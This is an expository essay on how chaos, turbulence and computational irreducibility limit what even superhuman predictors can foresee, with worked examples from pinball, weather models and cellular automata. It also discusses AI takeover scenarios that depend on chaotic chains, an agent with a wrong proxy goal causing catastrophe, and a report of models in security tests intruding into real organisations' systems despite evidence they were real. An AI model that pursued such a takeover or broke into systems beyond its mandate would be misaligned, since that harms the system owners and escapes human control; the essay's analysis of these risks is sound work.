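# Limits of foresight for superhuman predictors in complex and novel systems

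## The question and the terms it needs

A superhuman predictor is a system that forecasts better in some domain than the best people and the best earlier methods. Such systems already exist for several narrow tasks, including forecasting the weather some days ahead and predicting the shapes of proteins. Some are physics-based models, which forecast by solving equations for the known laws of a system, and others are learned predictors, which forecast from patterns in past data. As people let such systems act on their own forecasts, the limits of their foresight matter, particularly whether a system far better than people at prediction could still fail to foresee that its own action will end in disaster. This question is separate from that of a predictor's goals, which much of the literature on dangerous AI addresses instead.

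Those who doubt that such a system could fail in this way point out that catastrophes are hard to cause, because most actions do very little. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent at an electricity company, which would need considerable skill to write a change that the company accepts, let alone one that does serious harm. Large effects require a long chain of successful steps, and an agent needs an accurate model of the world to choose such a chain. It can use the same model to predict what else the chain will do. Where the model is uncertain, a good planner can choose plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things, as a commenter pointed out in the LessWrong discussion *Superintelligence is not omniscience*. For example, an engineer who cannot forecast gusts of wind can build a bridge that will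 stand in any of them. On this view, a very capable system that brought about a disaster would have foreseen it, and the fault would lie in its goals.

The opposing view is that acting and foreseeing require different knowledge. An agent can make an action succeed if it knows about the parts of the world on which success depends, but to know that the action is harmless, it needs to know about everything the action affects, for as long as the effects last. A person can light a match without knowing how dry the forest is. More intelligence may not close this gap. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, the essay behind the LessWrong discussion, Heninger and Johnson (2023) respond to Laplace's 1814 idea of an intellect for which nothing would be uncertain. They argue that every instrument has finite precision, that theories can be trusted only where people have tested them, and that in chaotic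 systems these small errors grow until the forecast is useless. Because many skills depend on predicting the results of one's own choices, AI Impacts, the research group that published the essay, concludes that some skills have a low ceiling for any intelligence. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, analysed a Bayesian model of a predictive agent and concluded that an agent cannot easily improve its predictions on its own. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* grants that chaos restricts what a superintelligence could do but argues that it could still outsmart humanity. If so, a system could be powerful enough to do enormous harm yet unable to predict parts of the future.

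Much depends on whether an agent is assumed to know its environment perfectly, as it is in a model by Marklund and colleagues. In their model, a designer gives an agent a proxy reward r̂, which only approximates the designer's true preferences r\*. The agent then picks the policy π with the highest expected proxy reward, the sum over outcomes o of ρ\*(o | π) r̂(o), where ρ\* is the true environment, a function that gives the probability of each outcome under each policy. They prove that, under stated conditions, this leads to catastrophe while simple or random behaviour is safe, so the risk comes from "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence". The proof is a good reason to fear a well-informed agent with a wrong goal. It has less bearing on foresight, because it assumes that the agent knows ρ\*. The dispute is about cases between random behaviour and perfect knowledge, in which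 an agent has a great deal of power but an incomplete model.

Present AI systems make serious errors, though often for reasons other than a limit on what they could know. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that models skilled enough to break into real organisations' systems during security tests had ignored or misread plain evidence that those systems were real. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the error of several 2025 models was systematic and how much varied between attempts. Larger models made fewer errors, but models' errors varied more the longer they reasoned, and the paper suggests that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. A critical post, *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, disputes how much the results support. Even if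 the paper is right, a system that answers correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next has the knowledge it needs but uses it unreliably.

### Foreseeing and predicting

To foresee an outcome is to give it a probability high enough that a careful agent would take it into account. Exact prediction requires much more. For example, nobody can predict when a given radioactive atom will decay, but a reactor core holds so many of these atoms that their combined heat follows a smooth curve. Engineers can therefore calculate that the core will stay hot after shutdown and foresee that it may melt if the cooling stops.

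How high a probability must be to justify a precaution depends on the stakes. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L that has probability p, it is worth taking when p × L > C, or equivalently when p > C/L. For a loss a million times as large as the cost of preventing it, a probability just above one in a million is enough. This low threshold favours the competence side, since a system can foresee a catastrophe while assigning it a very low probability. But the probability has to be tied to a particular action, because a predictor that gives every option the same small chance of some disaster provides no reason to prefer one to another. A predictor's unforeseeable region is the set of consequences it cannot foresee with the information it has.

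### Kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much a predictor learns, such as uncertainty about which face of a die the next roll will show. More knowledge would remove epistemic uncertainty, such as uncertainty about whether the die is loaded. The boundary between the two depends on the predictor. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a die roll is deterministic given enough microscopic information, and *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point about a coin toss. Uncertainty that looks aleatoric to people might therefore be epistemic for a better predictor, so human failure to predict something is weak evidence that nothing could predict it.

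Textbook definitions usually add that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, disproves this with a small example. All of a predictor's training data come from one place, where every result is a fair coin flip. At a second place, every result equals the same hidden bit, 0 or 1, which another fair flip settled in advance. The predictor can only give each value a 50 percent chance at the second place, even after a billion more observations from the first, because none of them carries any information about the hidden bit. One observation at the second place would remove the uncertainty completely. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that only data from a different source would remove. In a noisy version of the example, where a small share η of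 the data does come from the second place, the predictor needs on the order of 1/η observations before it learns much, or about a million if one observation in a million is informative.

The second place in Young's example is out of distribution for the predictor, meaning that it is unlike the cases in the predictor's training data. Similarly, a photograph taken at night is out of distribution for an animal-recognition program trained on daylight photographs.

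A predictor can be well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, and still lack the fact that decides a particular case. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if rain falls on 30 percent of the days to which she gave a 30 percent chance. Young's predictor is well calibrated because it gives a probability of one half that the hidden bit is 1, and over many problems of this kind the bit is 1 half the time. In any single problem, though, the answer is already fixed and the predictor doesn't know it. An agent about to do something for the first time faces a single problem, so a good calibration record doesn't prove that it has the fact it needs.

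Still, that predictor does give each answer a probability of one half, and a careful agent would act accordingly. It is better off than a predictor facing an unknown unknown, an outcome or mechanism that is missing from its list of possibilities and so gets no probability. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase famous at a news briefing on 12 February 2002. *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) connects his remark to the technical question of whether a decision-maker's list of possible states of the world is complete. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) likewise distinguishes a person who has the full list but does not know the probabilities from one who is unaware that an item exists. Piermont (2019), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, gives a medical example. A patient has looked up the frequencies of the diseases he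 might have, and his doctor then rules out one form of a disease that he had always treated as a single thing. The standard rule for updating probabilities gives him no way to use this news, because he never gave that form a probability.

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) shows how this affects a choice, using the story of a governor in colonial India who pays a bounty for dead cobras. In the governor's causal model, the bounty leads people to hunt snakes and the snakes disappear. In the true model, it also leads people to breed snakes, some of which escape. On the paper's scale, the governor expects a value of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, so he introduces the bounty and gets −5. His reasoning is correct given his beliefs, but the true model has probability zero in those beliefs, so it has no effect on the expected values he calculates or on his choice.

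An agent can, however, suspect that its list is incomplete. Halpern and colleagues represent this with a number ξ(a), the agent's estimate of the chance that action a will produce something its models cannot explain, and a value v\* for any such outcome. The value of the action is ξ(a) × v\* plus (1 − ξ(a)) × the expected value under the agent's models. This lets the agent be cautious about outcomes it cannot specify. How much this helps depends on whether the agent can tell actions likely to surprise it from safe ones. If it assigns the same ξ to the cobra bounty and an ordinary tax, ξ gives it no reason to be more wary of the bounty.

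### Four reasons why a forecast fails

Sometimes a prediction fails because the predictor does not know the starting state precisely enough. Pinball is a simple example. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* quotes an estimate that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. At that rate, an error of a tenth of a millimetre exceeds 30 centimetres after five hits. With better instruments, the predictor could forecast more hits before the error grew that large.

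In other cases the predictor knows the starting state and the rules, but the calculation is too long. Chess players see the whole board and know every rule, but nobody can follow all the continuations to the end of the game. More computing power helps, up to a point that depends on the problem.

The cobra bounty failed for a third reason, which was that the model lacked a mechanism. A more exact count of the snakes or faster arithmetic would have made the governor more confident in the wrong answer without correcting it.

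Finally, a forecast can change what it predicts. Depositors who hear that a bank is likely to fail can cause the failure by withdrawing their money, and drivers who hear that a road will be clear can fill it. A predictor will often face this problem if it acts on its own forecasts and people watch what it does.

Smith and Stern (2011), in *Uncertainty in science and its role in climate policy*, give policy-makers a partly similar list: imprecision, ambiguity, intractability and indeterminism. Intractability corresponds to a calculation that is too long to carry out, but the other terms overlap only loosely with the remaining reasons. Several reasons can contribute to one failure, so it is risky to infer the kind of ignorance behind it from a bad outcome alone.

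### The missing-knowledge test

The competence argument and its denial lead to different expectations about past disasters. One can compare them by asking what knowledge was missing in each disaster. This missing-knowledge test has three possible answers.

People could have foreseen some disasters by reasoning better from what they already knew. The cobra bounty is one example, since any governor knows that people will produce what he pays for. The intrusions that Anthropic described are another, because the models already had the evidence. Foreseeing other disasters would have required a new measurement, as with Young's hidden bit, where reasoning can't replace observing the second place. Nobody could have foreseen some outcomes before the act, because the act itself was the first thing that could reveal them. Young's example would be such a case if the only way to observe the second place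 were to carry out the dangerous action there.

If most disasters are failures of reasoning, the competence side gains considerable support, since we expect a more capable system to reason better. Disasters that called for a new measurement leave the matter open, because a capable system might notice that it lacked the measurement and make it, but only if it had some reason to look there. Disasters that nobody could have foreseen before the act support the denial. Hindsight can distort the test, because a mechanism seems obvious once somebody has explained it. To show that better reasoning would have been enough, one has to find the necessary facts in what people knew before the act, and then argue from those facts to the harm without relying on the knowledge that it happened.

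### Evidence about systems that do not exist yet

Nobody can test a predictor more capable than any yet built, so the evidence is indirect. Mathematical results apply to the widest range of predictors. Heninger and Johnson define superintelligence as unlimited cognitive ability within the laws of physics, so a limit that holds for it also holds for every weaker system. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), makes the related point that the physical laws that constrain people will also constrain a superintelligence. But a theorem applies only where its assumptions hold, and a proof that some outcomes are unpredictable does not show whether any of them are disasters.

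Controlled experiments can isolate a cause in a way that histories cannot. A researcher can remove every example of a certain event from a learned predictor's training data and see what the predictor does when the event occurs. The result covers one design trained on one body of data, and the next design may do better. Records from real use show how predictors handle events that nobody chose as tests, but the worst events are so rare that a long and excellent record may contain none of them.

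Histories of expert failure are the only direct evidence that harmful mechanisms missing from everyone's models exist and have mattered. But those experts had human limits of time, memory and attention, and a superhuman predictor might have caught what they missed, so each case needs the missing-knowledge test before it can count for either side. These findings are also hard to apply to a system that makes plans no person would make. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) points out that the developers of a system with superhuman skill in a narrow domain could predict that it would try to win, but not which moves it would make. People in that position can expect a stronger system to reach its goals more often, but they are much less able to say which parts of the world its plans will affect, and so which gaps in its knowledge will matter.

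## Chaos and the limited return on better measurement

When a predictor knows a system's starting state only roughly, how far ahead it can forecast depends on how fast its errors grow. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially on average, so two starting states that no instrument can tell apart may lead to quite different outcomes. Lorenz (1975) pointed out that if observations cannot show which of several similar states is the true one, a forecaster has no basis for saying which of the later states will follow.

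### The horizon formula

Let δ be the initial error and Δ the largest error that the user of a forecast can tolerate. If errors grow at a rate λ, the Lyapunov exponent, then after a time t the error is about δe^(λt). The forecast stops being useful at the time T when δe^(λT) = Δ. Taking logarithms gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

If Δ is the typical difference between two randomly chosen states of the system, then T is the forecast horizon, the time after which the forecast is no better than the long-run average.

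If better instruments make the initial error a thousand times smaller, the horizon becomes (1/λ) ln(1000Δ/δ), which equals T + (ln 1000)/λ, or about T + 6.9/λ. Each further thousandfold improvement adds the same amount of time, however long the horizon already is. To double the horizon, a predictor has to square the ratio Δ/δ. If its initial error was a thousandth of the tolerable error, it must reduce that to a millionth of the tolerable error to double the horizon, and to a billionth to triple it.

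The value of the extra time depends on the system. According to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), the Lyapunov time 1/λ is typically less than a second for chaos among the neurons of a brain, and probably at least 100,000 years for the churning of the Earth's mantle. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would therefore add less than seven seconds to a forecast of the neurons, but probably at least 690,000 years to a forecast of the mantle. Chaos in the mantle doesn't limit any forecast that people need. Earthquakes are hard to predict for other reasons, including the difficulty of measuring conditions inside a fault.

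### Twelve bounces of a pinball

The fivefold growth of errors in pinball follows from simple geometry, and it shows how quickly the formula reaches physical limits. A simplified machine has three round disks of radius R = 2 cm, set in a triangle with gaps of L = 5 cm between them, on a flat table without friction. The ball moves in straight lines at constant speed and bounces off each disk as light bounces off a mirror. The problem is to predict the order in which it will hit the disks.

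Imagine two launches on parallel paths a tiny distance db apart. A path that passes the centre of a disk at a distance b meets the surface at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. The second path meets it at a slightly different angle, and the difference dθ satisfies db = R cos θ dθ. Because the bounce doubles this difference, the two paths leave the disk with an angle of 2dθ between them. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2L dθ apart, which equals (2L/R) × db/cos θ. Since cos θ is never more than 1, each bounce multiplies the separation by at least

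2L/R = (2 × 5)/2 = 5.

After 12 bounces the factor is at least 5¹², or about 244 million. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, roughly the size of an atom, grows to at least 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a disk. If one path leads to the centre of a disk, the other misses the disk.

In the horizon formula, λ is ln 5 per bounce. A camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre allows a forecast of about 3.3 bounces before the error reaches 2 cm. A camera a thousand times more accurate allows 7.6 bounces, and another thousandfold improvement, to the size of an atom, allows 11.9. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents further gains, because measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain, and the velocity error ruins the forecast after a similar number of bounces. More intelligence or a faster computer would not help, since the geometry is easy to compute. This limit therefore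 differs from computational irreducibility, where the only way to learn an outcome is to work through every step that leads to it.

### Flows with many scales

Without the quantum limit, a pinball player could predict the ball's path as far ahead as they liked by measuring its starting state precisely enough. The same is true of the three equations that Lorenz published in 1963, which became the standard example of chaos. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains why better measurement probably can't extend weather forecasts indefinitely. In 1969 Lorenz proposed that in some fluids with motion on many scales, two almost identical states become as different as randomly chosen ones within a finite time that "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Palmer and two colleagues had earlier named this *the real butterfly effect*, to distinguish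 it from pinball's ordinary sensitivity to small errors.

Small eddies change faster than large ones, and this is what produces the limit. In a storm system hundreds of kilometres wide, forecast errors double every three days or so. Errors in the individual clouds double sooner, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds sooner still. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air in each box as uniform. Halving the size of the boxes removes the errors at the old smallest scale, but the errors that remain are at a smaller scale, where they grow faster. Palmer supposes that a model gives good forecasts of storm systems for 7 days, and that each halving adds half as much time as the one before. Infinitely small boxes would then give a horizon of

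7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 7 × 2 = 14 days.

If the coarsest scale gives a forecast horizon of T₀ and each finer scale adds r times as much time as the last, where r is less than 1, the total horizon is T₀/(1 − r). In Kolmogorov's standard theory of turbulence, an eddy's turnover time is proportional to the two-thirds power of its size. If each scale is half the size of the last, r is about 0.63 and the total is about 2.7 T₀. The total is finite only because smaller eddies turn over faster. In flows with too little energy at small scales, smaller eddies don't turn over faster, and the horizon has no finite limit.

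One formula covers both pinball and turbulence if the growth rate λ depends on the size x of the error. The horizon is then the integral of dx/(x λ(x)) from δ to Δ. A constant λ gives the logarithm again. If λ(x) = c/xᵖ, where c and p are positive, the smallest errors grow fastest, and the integral is (Δᵖ − δᵖ)/(cp), which never exceeds Δᵖ/(cp) however small δ becomes. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) uses a size-dependent growth rate like this to connect the two kinds of chaos.

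Studies of turbulence fit Lorenz's proposal. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) compared pairs of similar states in turbulence data. The difference between the two states depended on their initial similarity at short delays but not at the longest ones, and the most similar pairs diverged fastest. *Designing turbulence through hierarchies* (2026) followed copies of a model that started from the same state and differed only in thermal noise, the random jostling of molecules. The time the noise took to reach the largest scale stayed finite, however small the scale at which it entered. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the smallest disturbances grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in two physics-based models of the atmosphere, although the learned weather models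 it tested lacked this effect.

In 2024 Palmer wrote that no one knew whether the limit follows strictly from the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion. Palmer linked the question to a then-unsolved problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars. An AI system has since settled that problem. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that a fluid starting smoothly at rest, under a smooth force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. Real fluids consist of molecules and cannot do this, so the result has no immediate practical consequences, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) noted.

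Two other proofs bear more directly on prediction. *Nonuniqueness of Leray-Hopf solutions to the unforced incompressible 3D Navier-Stokes Equation* (2025) used a computer-assisted argument to show that a single starting state can have infinitely many solutions, even with no outside force. Hou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Viscous Cascade Construction of Nonunique Leray–Hopf Solutions*, proved the same kind of result without a computer. In these cases, even perfect knowledge of the starting state is not enough to predict the future. But no real wind resembles these starting states, which are smooth everywhere except at one point, so the evidence for Lorenz's limit in ordinary air still comes from models and measurements.

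### The limit for weather

Theory guarantees that predictability eventually decays but, as Lorenz noted, it does not give the rate, which is estimated from models. The familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts goes back to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

*What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tested the figure with much finer models, using ensembles from the European forecasting centre's 9-km model and pairs of almost identical runs of an American 3-km model. It again found a limit of about two weeks on average for the middle latitudes, where most people live. Penn State, Zhang's university, reported that reliable forecasts then reached nine or ten days and that new technology could add four or five more. The team's *Reply to "Comments on 'What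 Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020), a response to Žagar and Szunyogh's criticism of its methods, said that gaining those days would require a nearly perfect model and an initial error of perhaps a tenth of the current one.

The main challenge to this limit is Vonich and Hakim's *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2026). They used GraphCast, Google DeepMind's machine-learning weather model, to make hindcasts (forecasts of past weather). They ran GraphCast from the recorded state of the atmosphere and compared the result with the weather that followed. They then calculated how much each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, adjusted all the numbers slightly, and ran the model again. After many rounds, they repeated the process over longer periods, up to 32 days.

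For 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the error at ten days by 86 percent on average, and by at least 77 percent in every case. A smaller set of 61 hindcasts, fitted to the full 32 days, kept some skill to day 33 and practically useful skill to day 27.5. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state. Vonich and Hakim infer that large-scale patterns in the atmosphere are predictable for at least this long, and that errors in small eddies may affect them only weakly. Earlier work by Durran and Gingrich (2014) gives this some support. They studied simulations of two winter storms in which the largest initial errors were at the longest wavelengths, and suggested that large-scale errors may often be what limits such forecasts.

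However, Vonich and Hakim needed the weather of the following weeks to find the starting state for each hindcast. A forecaster doesn't have that information yet, and many candidate states fit the day's observations equally well. The hindcasts are evidence that GraphCast has a starting state from which it can track the weather for a month, but there is no known way to identify that state in time to make a forecast.

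The adjusted state may not be the true one, because the adjustment can also compensate for faults in the model. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to a second learned model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21 percent, at four days, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast at the same range. In a November 2026 paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, they left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit the known weather. This reduced the error over ten days by 76 percent, almost as much as the 79 percent from adjusting the starting state. When they accepted only changes to the starting state that also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast, GraphCast's gain from the new starting states alone fell from 79 to 31 percent. They now say it is uncertain whether the 30-day hindcasts show a longer limit for the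 atmosphere, since part of the fit may be overfitting, a match to the details of one outcome that would not carry over to others.

How far ahead weather can be forecast is therefore less settled than the two-week figure suggests. But GraphCast is itself chaotic. When it started from nearly identical states, the difference between its forecasts doubled about once a day, so a starting error a thousand times smaller would extend its forecasts by only about ten days. Even a horizon of a month would be short compared with the years over which a large action can have effects.

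### What remains predictable

Beyond the horizon, a predictor can often still forecast statistics, though not details. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but it will almost certainly be higher than on most days in January. Forecasters estimate probabilities with ensembles, typically of about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. The narrower the spread of the forecasts, the more predictable the state of the atmosphere. Palmer describes how relief agencies set a probability threshold in advance, based on the costs and benefits of acting, and send food and medicine before a storm when its forecast probability passes the threshold. *Beyond chaos* (2025), a review of turbulence research, concludes that classical physics should aim to forecast such probabilities rather than one certain future.

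Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of system in which the statistics are unpredictable too. Some chaotic systems are multistable, meaning they can settle into any of several long-run patterns, or attractors, depending on how they start. A small error near the boundary between two attractors then makes even the averages uncertain. In other systems the statistics drift unpredictably, so past averages are a poor guide to later ones. Some regularities can survive even then, such as the way a turbulent fluid divides its energy between large and small eddies, and a superhuman predictor might find others that people have missed.

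A predictor that knows of two attractors can foresee both by giving each a probability. Chaos makes it harder to foresee the results of a particular action. Waving a hand today may decide whether a hurricane forms next year, but it is about as likely to prevent one as to cause one, so the best forecast for next year's hurricanes is the same whether or not the person waves. No predictor will ever be able to foresee some of an action's real consequences. A predictor can still foresee how an action shifts the statistics. For example, it can foresee that greenhouse gases will change the average climate without forecasting individual storms.

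### Prediction and control

Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos puts a low ceiling on some skills, and their most important example is the human brain. If parts of its behaviour are chaotic, a superintelligence could not simulate a person, try out a thousand sentences and pick the one that works. AI Impacts applies the argument to a familiar kind of story, in which an AI takes over the world through a long chain of events that starts when it says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice. Somewhere in the chain the plan would depend on a chaotic process, and no intelligence could predict what would follow.

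This is a good argument against plans of that kind, but critics reply that it proves too much if taken as a general limit on superintelligence, since people also live among chaotic systems and have still travelled to the Moon. A superintelligence would be limited to little more than people can do only if people had already found nearly all the regularities worth using. Chaos theory gives no reason to think they have, and AI Impacts itself accepts that intelligence brings some advantage even where there is chaos.

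Pinball is also a weak example of a task with a low ceiling. Expert players catch the ball on a flipper, hold it still, and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. The ball spends little time among the disks, so players can keep a high score without predicting twelve bounces. An agent that can choose where to act may never need the forecasts that chaos rules out.

A predictor that cannot avoid the chaotic region may be able to control the system by feedback. Suppose a controller measures the system with error δ, corrects its course, and repeats this at intervals of τ. Between corrections the error grows to at most about δe^(λτ), which stays below Δ as long as τ is shorter than the horizon T. The controller can therefore keep the system on course indefinitely, provided it can forecast slightly further ahead than the time it needs to react. Fast controllers in fusion experiments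 hold turbulent plasma in place this way, by constantly adjusting magnetic fields. Some systems can be stabilized without any measurement; a pendulum, for example, will stand upside down if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough.

Chaos can even reduce the effort needed for control, because a small push at a sensitive moment has a large effect later. But as one commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay observed, a chaotic system stops behaving as directed once the controller loses contact with it. Anyone steering the weather would have to adjust the inputs every day as the uncertainty grew. Other agents with their own fast feedback can also cancel a small push before it grows. Feedback protects only the quantities the controller measures, so harm that builds up elsewhere goes uncorrected.

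### Acts that cannot be corrected

An irreversible act can't be corrected later, so the interval τ until the next correction is infinite and exceeds any finite forecast horizon. The outcome then depends on what the agent knew when it acted, and even great skill at using feedback can't make up for a poor forecast.

Before acting, an agent can still gain some control by trying a reversible version of the action first, or by choosing a design whose outcome does not depend on chaotic details. After acting, it may be able to limit the damage even if it cannot undo the cause. For example, people cannot stop a hurricane, but they can move out of its path, and decades earlier a government can discourage them from building on the coast. Such measures work only if somebody has foreseen the kind of harm to prepare for, and a trial is informative only if the harm would appear during it.

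Suppose a pinball machine has no flippers and one ball, which will set off a bomb if it falls into a certain pocket. If the ball bounces twelve times first, chaos prevents the player from telling a safe launch from a fatal one. But she can still calculate from the table's layout that, say, one launch in fifty ends in the pocket, and a careful player would refuse to launch at all. If the pocket were hidden and she had no reason to suspect it, she would calculate a probability of zero, and her mistake would come from not knowing about the pocket rather than from an atom-sized error in measuring the ball's position.

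## Computational and logical limits on prediction

Even a predictor with exact laws and exact measurements faces computational and logical limits. It has to calculate what will happen. Calculating a pinball's path is quick, but in other systems the calculation may take so long that the answer comes after the event. For some questions, no method can be right every time.

### Processes without a shortcut

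The physicist Stephen Wolfram called a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its state at step n in substantially fewer steps than running the process itself. His standard examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each on or off, that update simultaneously at every step. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, and a rule assigns on or off to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

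Under rule 90, a cell will be on at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is on now. The rule turns a single on cell into Pascal's triangle with the even numbers left out. After n steps the pattern can occupy n + 1 positions, numbered k = 0 to n, and cell k is on when the binomial coefficient n!/(k!(n − k)!) is odd. After four steps the coefficients are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, so only the two end cells are on. A coefficient is odd exactly when k and n − k have no 1 in the same place in binary. Predicting a cell after a million steps therefore only requires comparing two binary numbers of at most 20 digits.

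*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives a similar shortcut for rule 102 that works for any starting row. At each step, a cell adds its right-hand neighbour's value to its own and is on if the sum is odd. Over two steps, the neighbour's value enters the sum twice and cancels out. Repeating this argument shows that a cell's state after 1,024 steps depends only on its own starting state and that of the cell 1,024 places to its right. A step-by-step simulation would need 524,800 cell updates to get the same answer.

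Rule 30 is a simple rule for updating a row of cells, each of which is on or off. A cell will be on at the next step if exactly one of two conditions holds: its left neighbour is on, or the cell itself or its right neighbour (or both) is on. Yet when the pattern starts from a single on cell, its centre column looks random, with 500,025,038 of the first billion cells on. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Wolfram offered a total of $30,000 for the answers to three questions about this column. One is whether anyone can compute its nth cell in fewer than about n steps. Running the rule directly takes about n² cell updates.

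All three questions were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, the website of a project working on the first. A month earlier, Condrey (2026) had proved in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* that the column can never become permanently on or permanently off, but this does not rule out longer repeating patterns. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that a machine with a fixed number of internal states would need at least 8,191 of them to compute the nth cell by reading the binary digits of n from the lowest upwards. This excludes only the smallest such machines.

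Nobody has found a shortcut for computing rule 30's center column or proved that none exists. Wolfram compares the column to the digits of π. Mathematicians assumed that finding the nth digit of π required all the earlier ones until Simon Plouffe discovered a way to skip them in 1995. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on what a superintelligence could know, notes that no general procedure can tell whether a process has a shortcut. A superhuman mathematician might therefore find shortcuts that people have missed, but could not tell in every case whether to keep looking.

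Even an irreducible process is predictable if the predictor's computer is faster than the process. Suppose a row of lamps follows rule 30 and changes once a second. The lamps take 11.6 days to reach step one million, while a computer that updates a billion simulated lamps a second gets there in about 17 minutes. A computer 100 times as fast can simulate ten times as many steps in the same time, whereas measuring a chaotic system 100 times as precisely adds only a fixed amount to the forecast horizon. But no computer could simulate every atom of a city faster than the city changes.

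Extra computation can help much less when a predictor has to search through branching possibilities. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) tested this with the chess program Stockfish in 100 half-finished games. A move counted as good if it was among the three best that Stockfish found after examining about 17 billion positions. Stockfish chose a good move about as often after examining eight million positions as after a billion. The paper concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning. That is a lot to infer from one program, particularly since Stockfish itself set the standard, so the test could not reveal positions that it always misjudges. The paper also mentions that AlphaZero, a learned system, beat Stockfish decisively, and it estimates that a player who finds a better move only 5 percent of the time will win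 60 to 70 percent of games.

### Coarse descriptions

Someone who wants to avoid a disaster rarely needs to know the state of every cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for simpler descriptions of Wolfram's 256 automata. They divided the row into blocks of N cells, replaced each block with one coarse cell, and searched for a rule that the coarse cells would obey. If f is the original rule, g the coarse rule and P the replacement of blocks by coarse cells, they required that

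P(fᴺ(x)) = g(P(x))

for every starting row x. In words, running the original automaton for N steps and then simplifying must give exactly the same result as simplifying first and running the coarse rule for one step. They found a coarse description for 240 of the 256 rules.

One of these is rule 146, which produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld used blocks of three and counted a coarse cell as on only if all three of its cells were on. The coarse cells then obey rule 128, under which a cell stays on only if both its neighbours are on too. Unbroken runs of "on" coarse cells therefore shrink from both ends at a constant rate, and a predictor can calculate when each will disappear without following the rest of the pattern.

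Rule 110 is a better test because it can carry out any computation that a computer can, so Israeli and Goldenfeld count it as irreducible. Yet rule 110 never produces the sequence off, on, off, on, off, which can therefore occur only in the starting row. If that sequence represented a disaster, a predictor could rule it out at every later step without running the simulation.

A predictor may therefore be able to foresee a disaster in an irreducible process, or safely rule one out. In a longer 2006 paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld argued that such coarse-grained descriptions should be common, because the rules governing large blocks tend to be simple. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of air, whose molecules move chaotically while its pressure, volume and temperature obey the simple gas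 law pV = nRT. An engineer can use that law to predict that a sealed tank will burst if it gets too hot.

*Mastering Uncertainty* also says that irreducibility reflects a failure to identify the relevant variables. This seems too strong, because a coarse description can answer only questions that don't depend on the details it leaves out. *The Structure of Opacity* compares such a description to a subway map, which helps a traveller get from Brooklyn to Queens but doesn't show where the hills are. The coarse description of rule 110 covers the fate of a single five-cell pattern. If a harm depends on one small event, such as a copying error that makes a virus more contagious, averages may show that the event is likely but not when or where it will happen.

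Some automata may have no coarse description at all. Israeli and Goldenfeld found none for 16 of the 256 rules, including Rule 30, but suspected that they only lacked computing power. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched the same 256 rules with a faster method and blocks of up to seven cells. They also found none for those 16, and it is not known whether larger blocks would work. A predictor also has to use a description that includes the harm in question. The people who assemble a learned predictor's training data often determine which description it uses, by recording only coarse averages.

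### Undecidable motion

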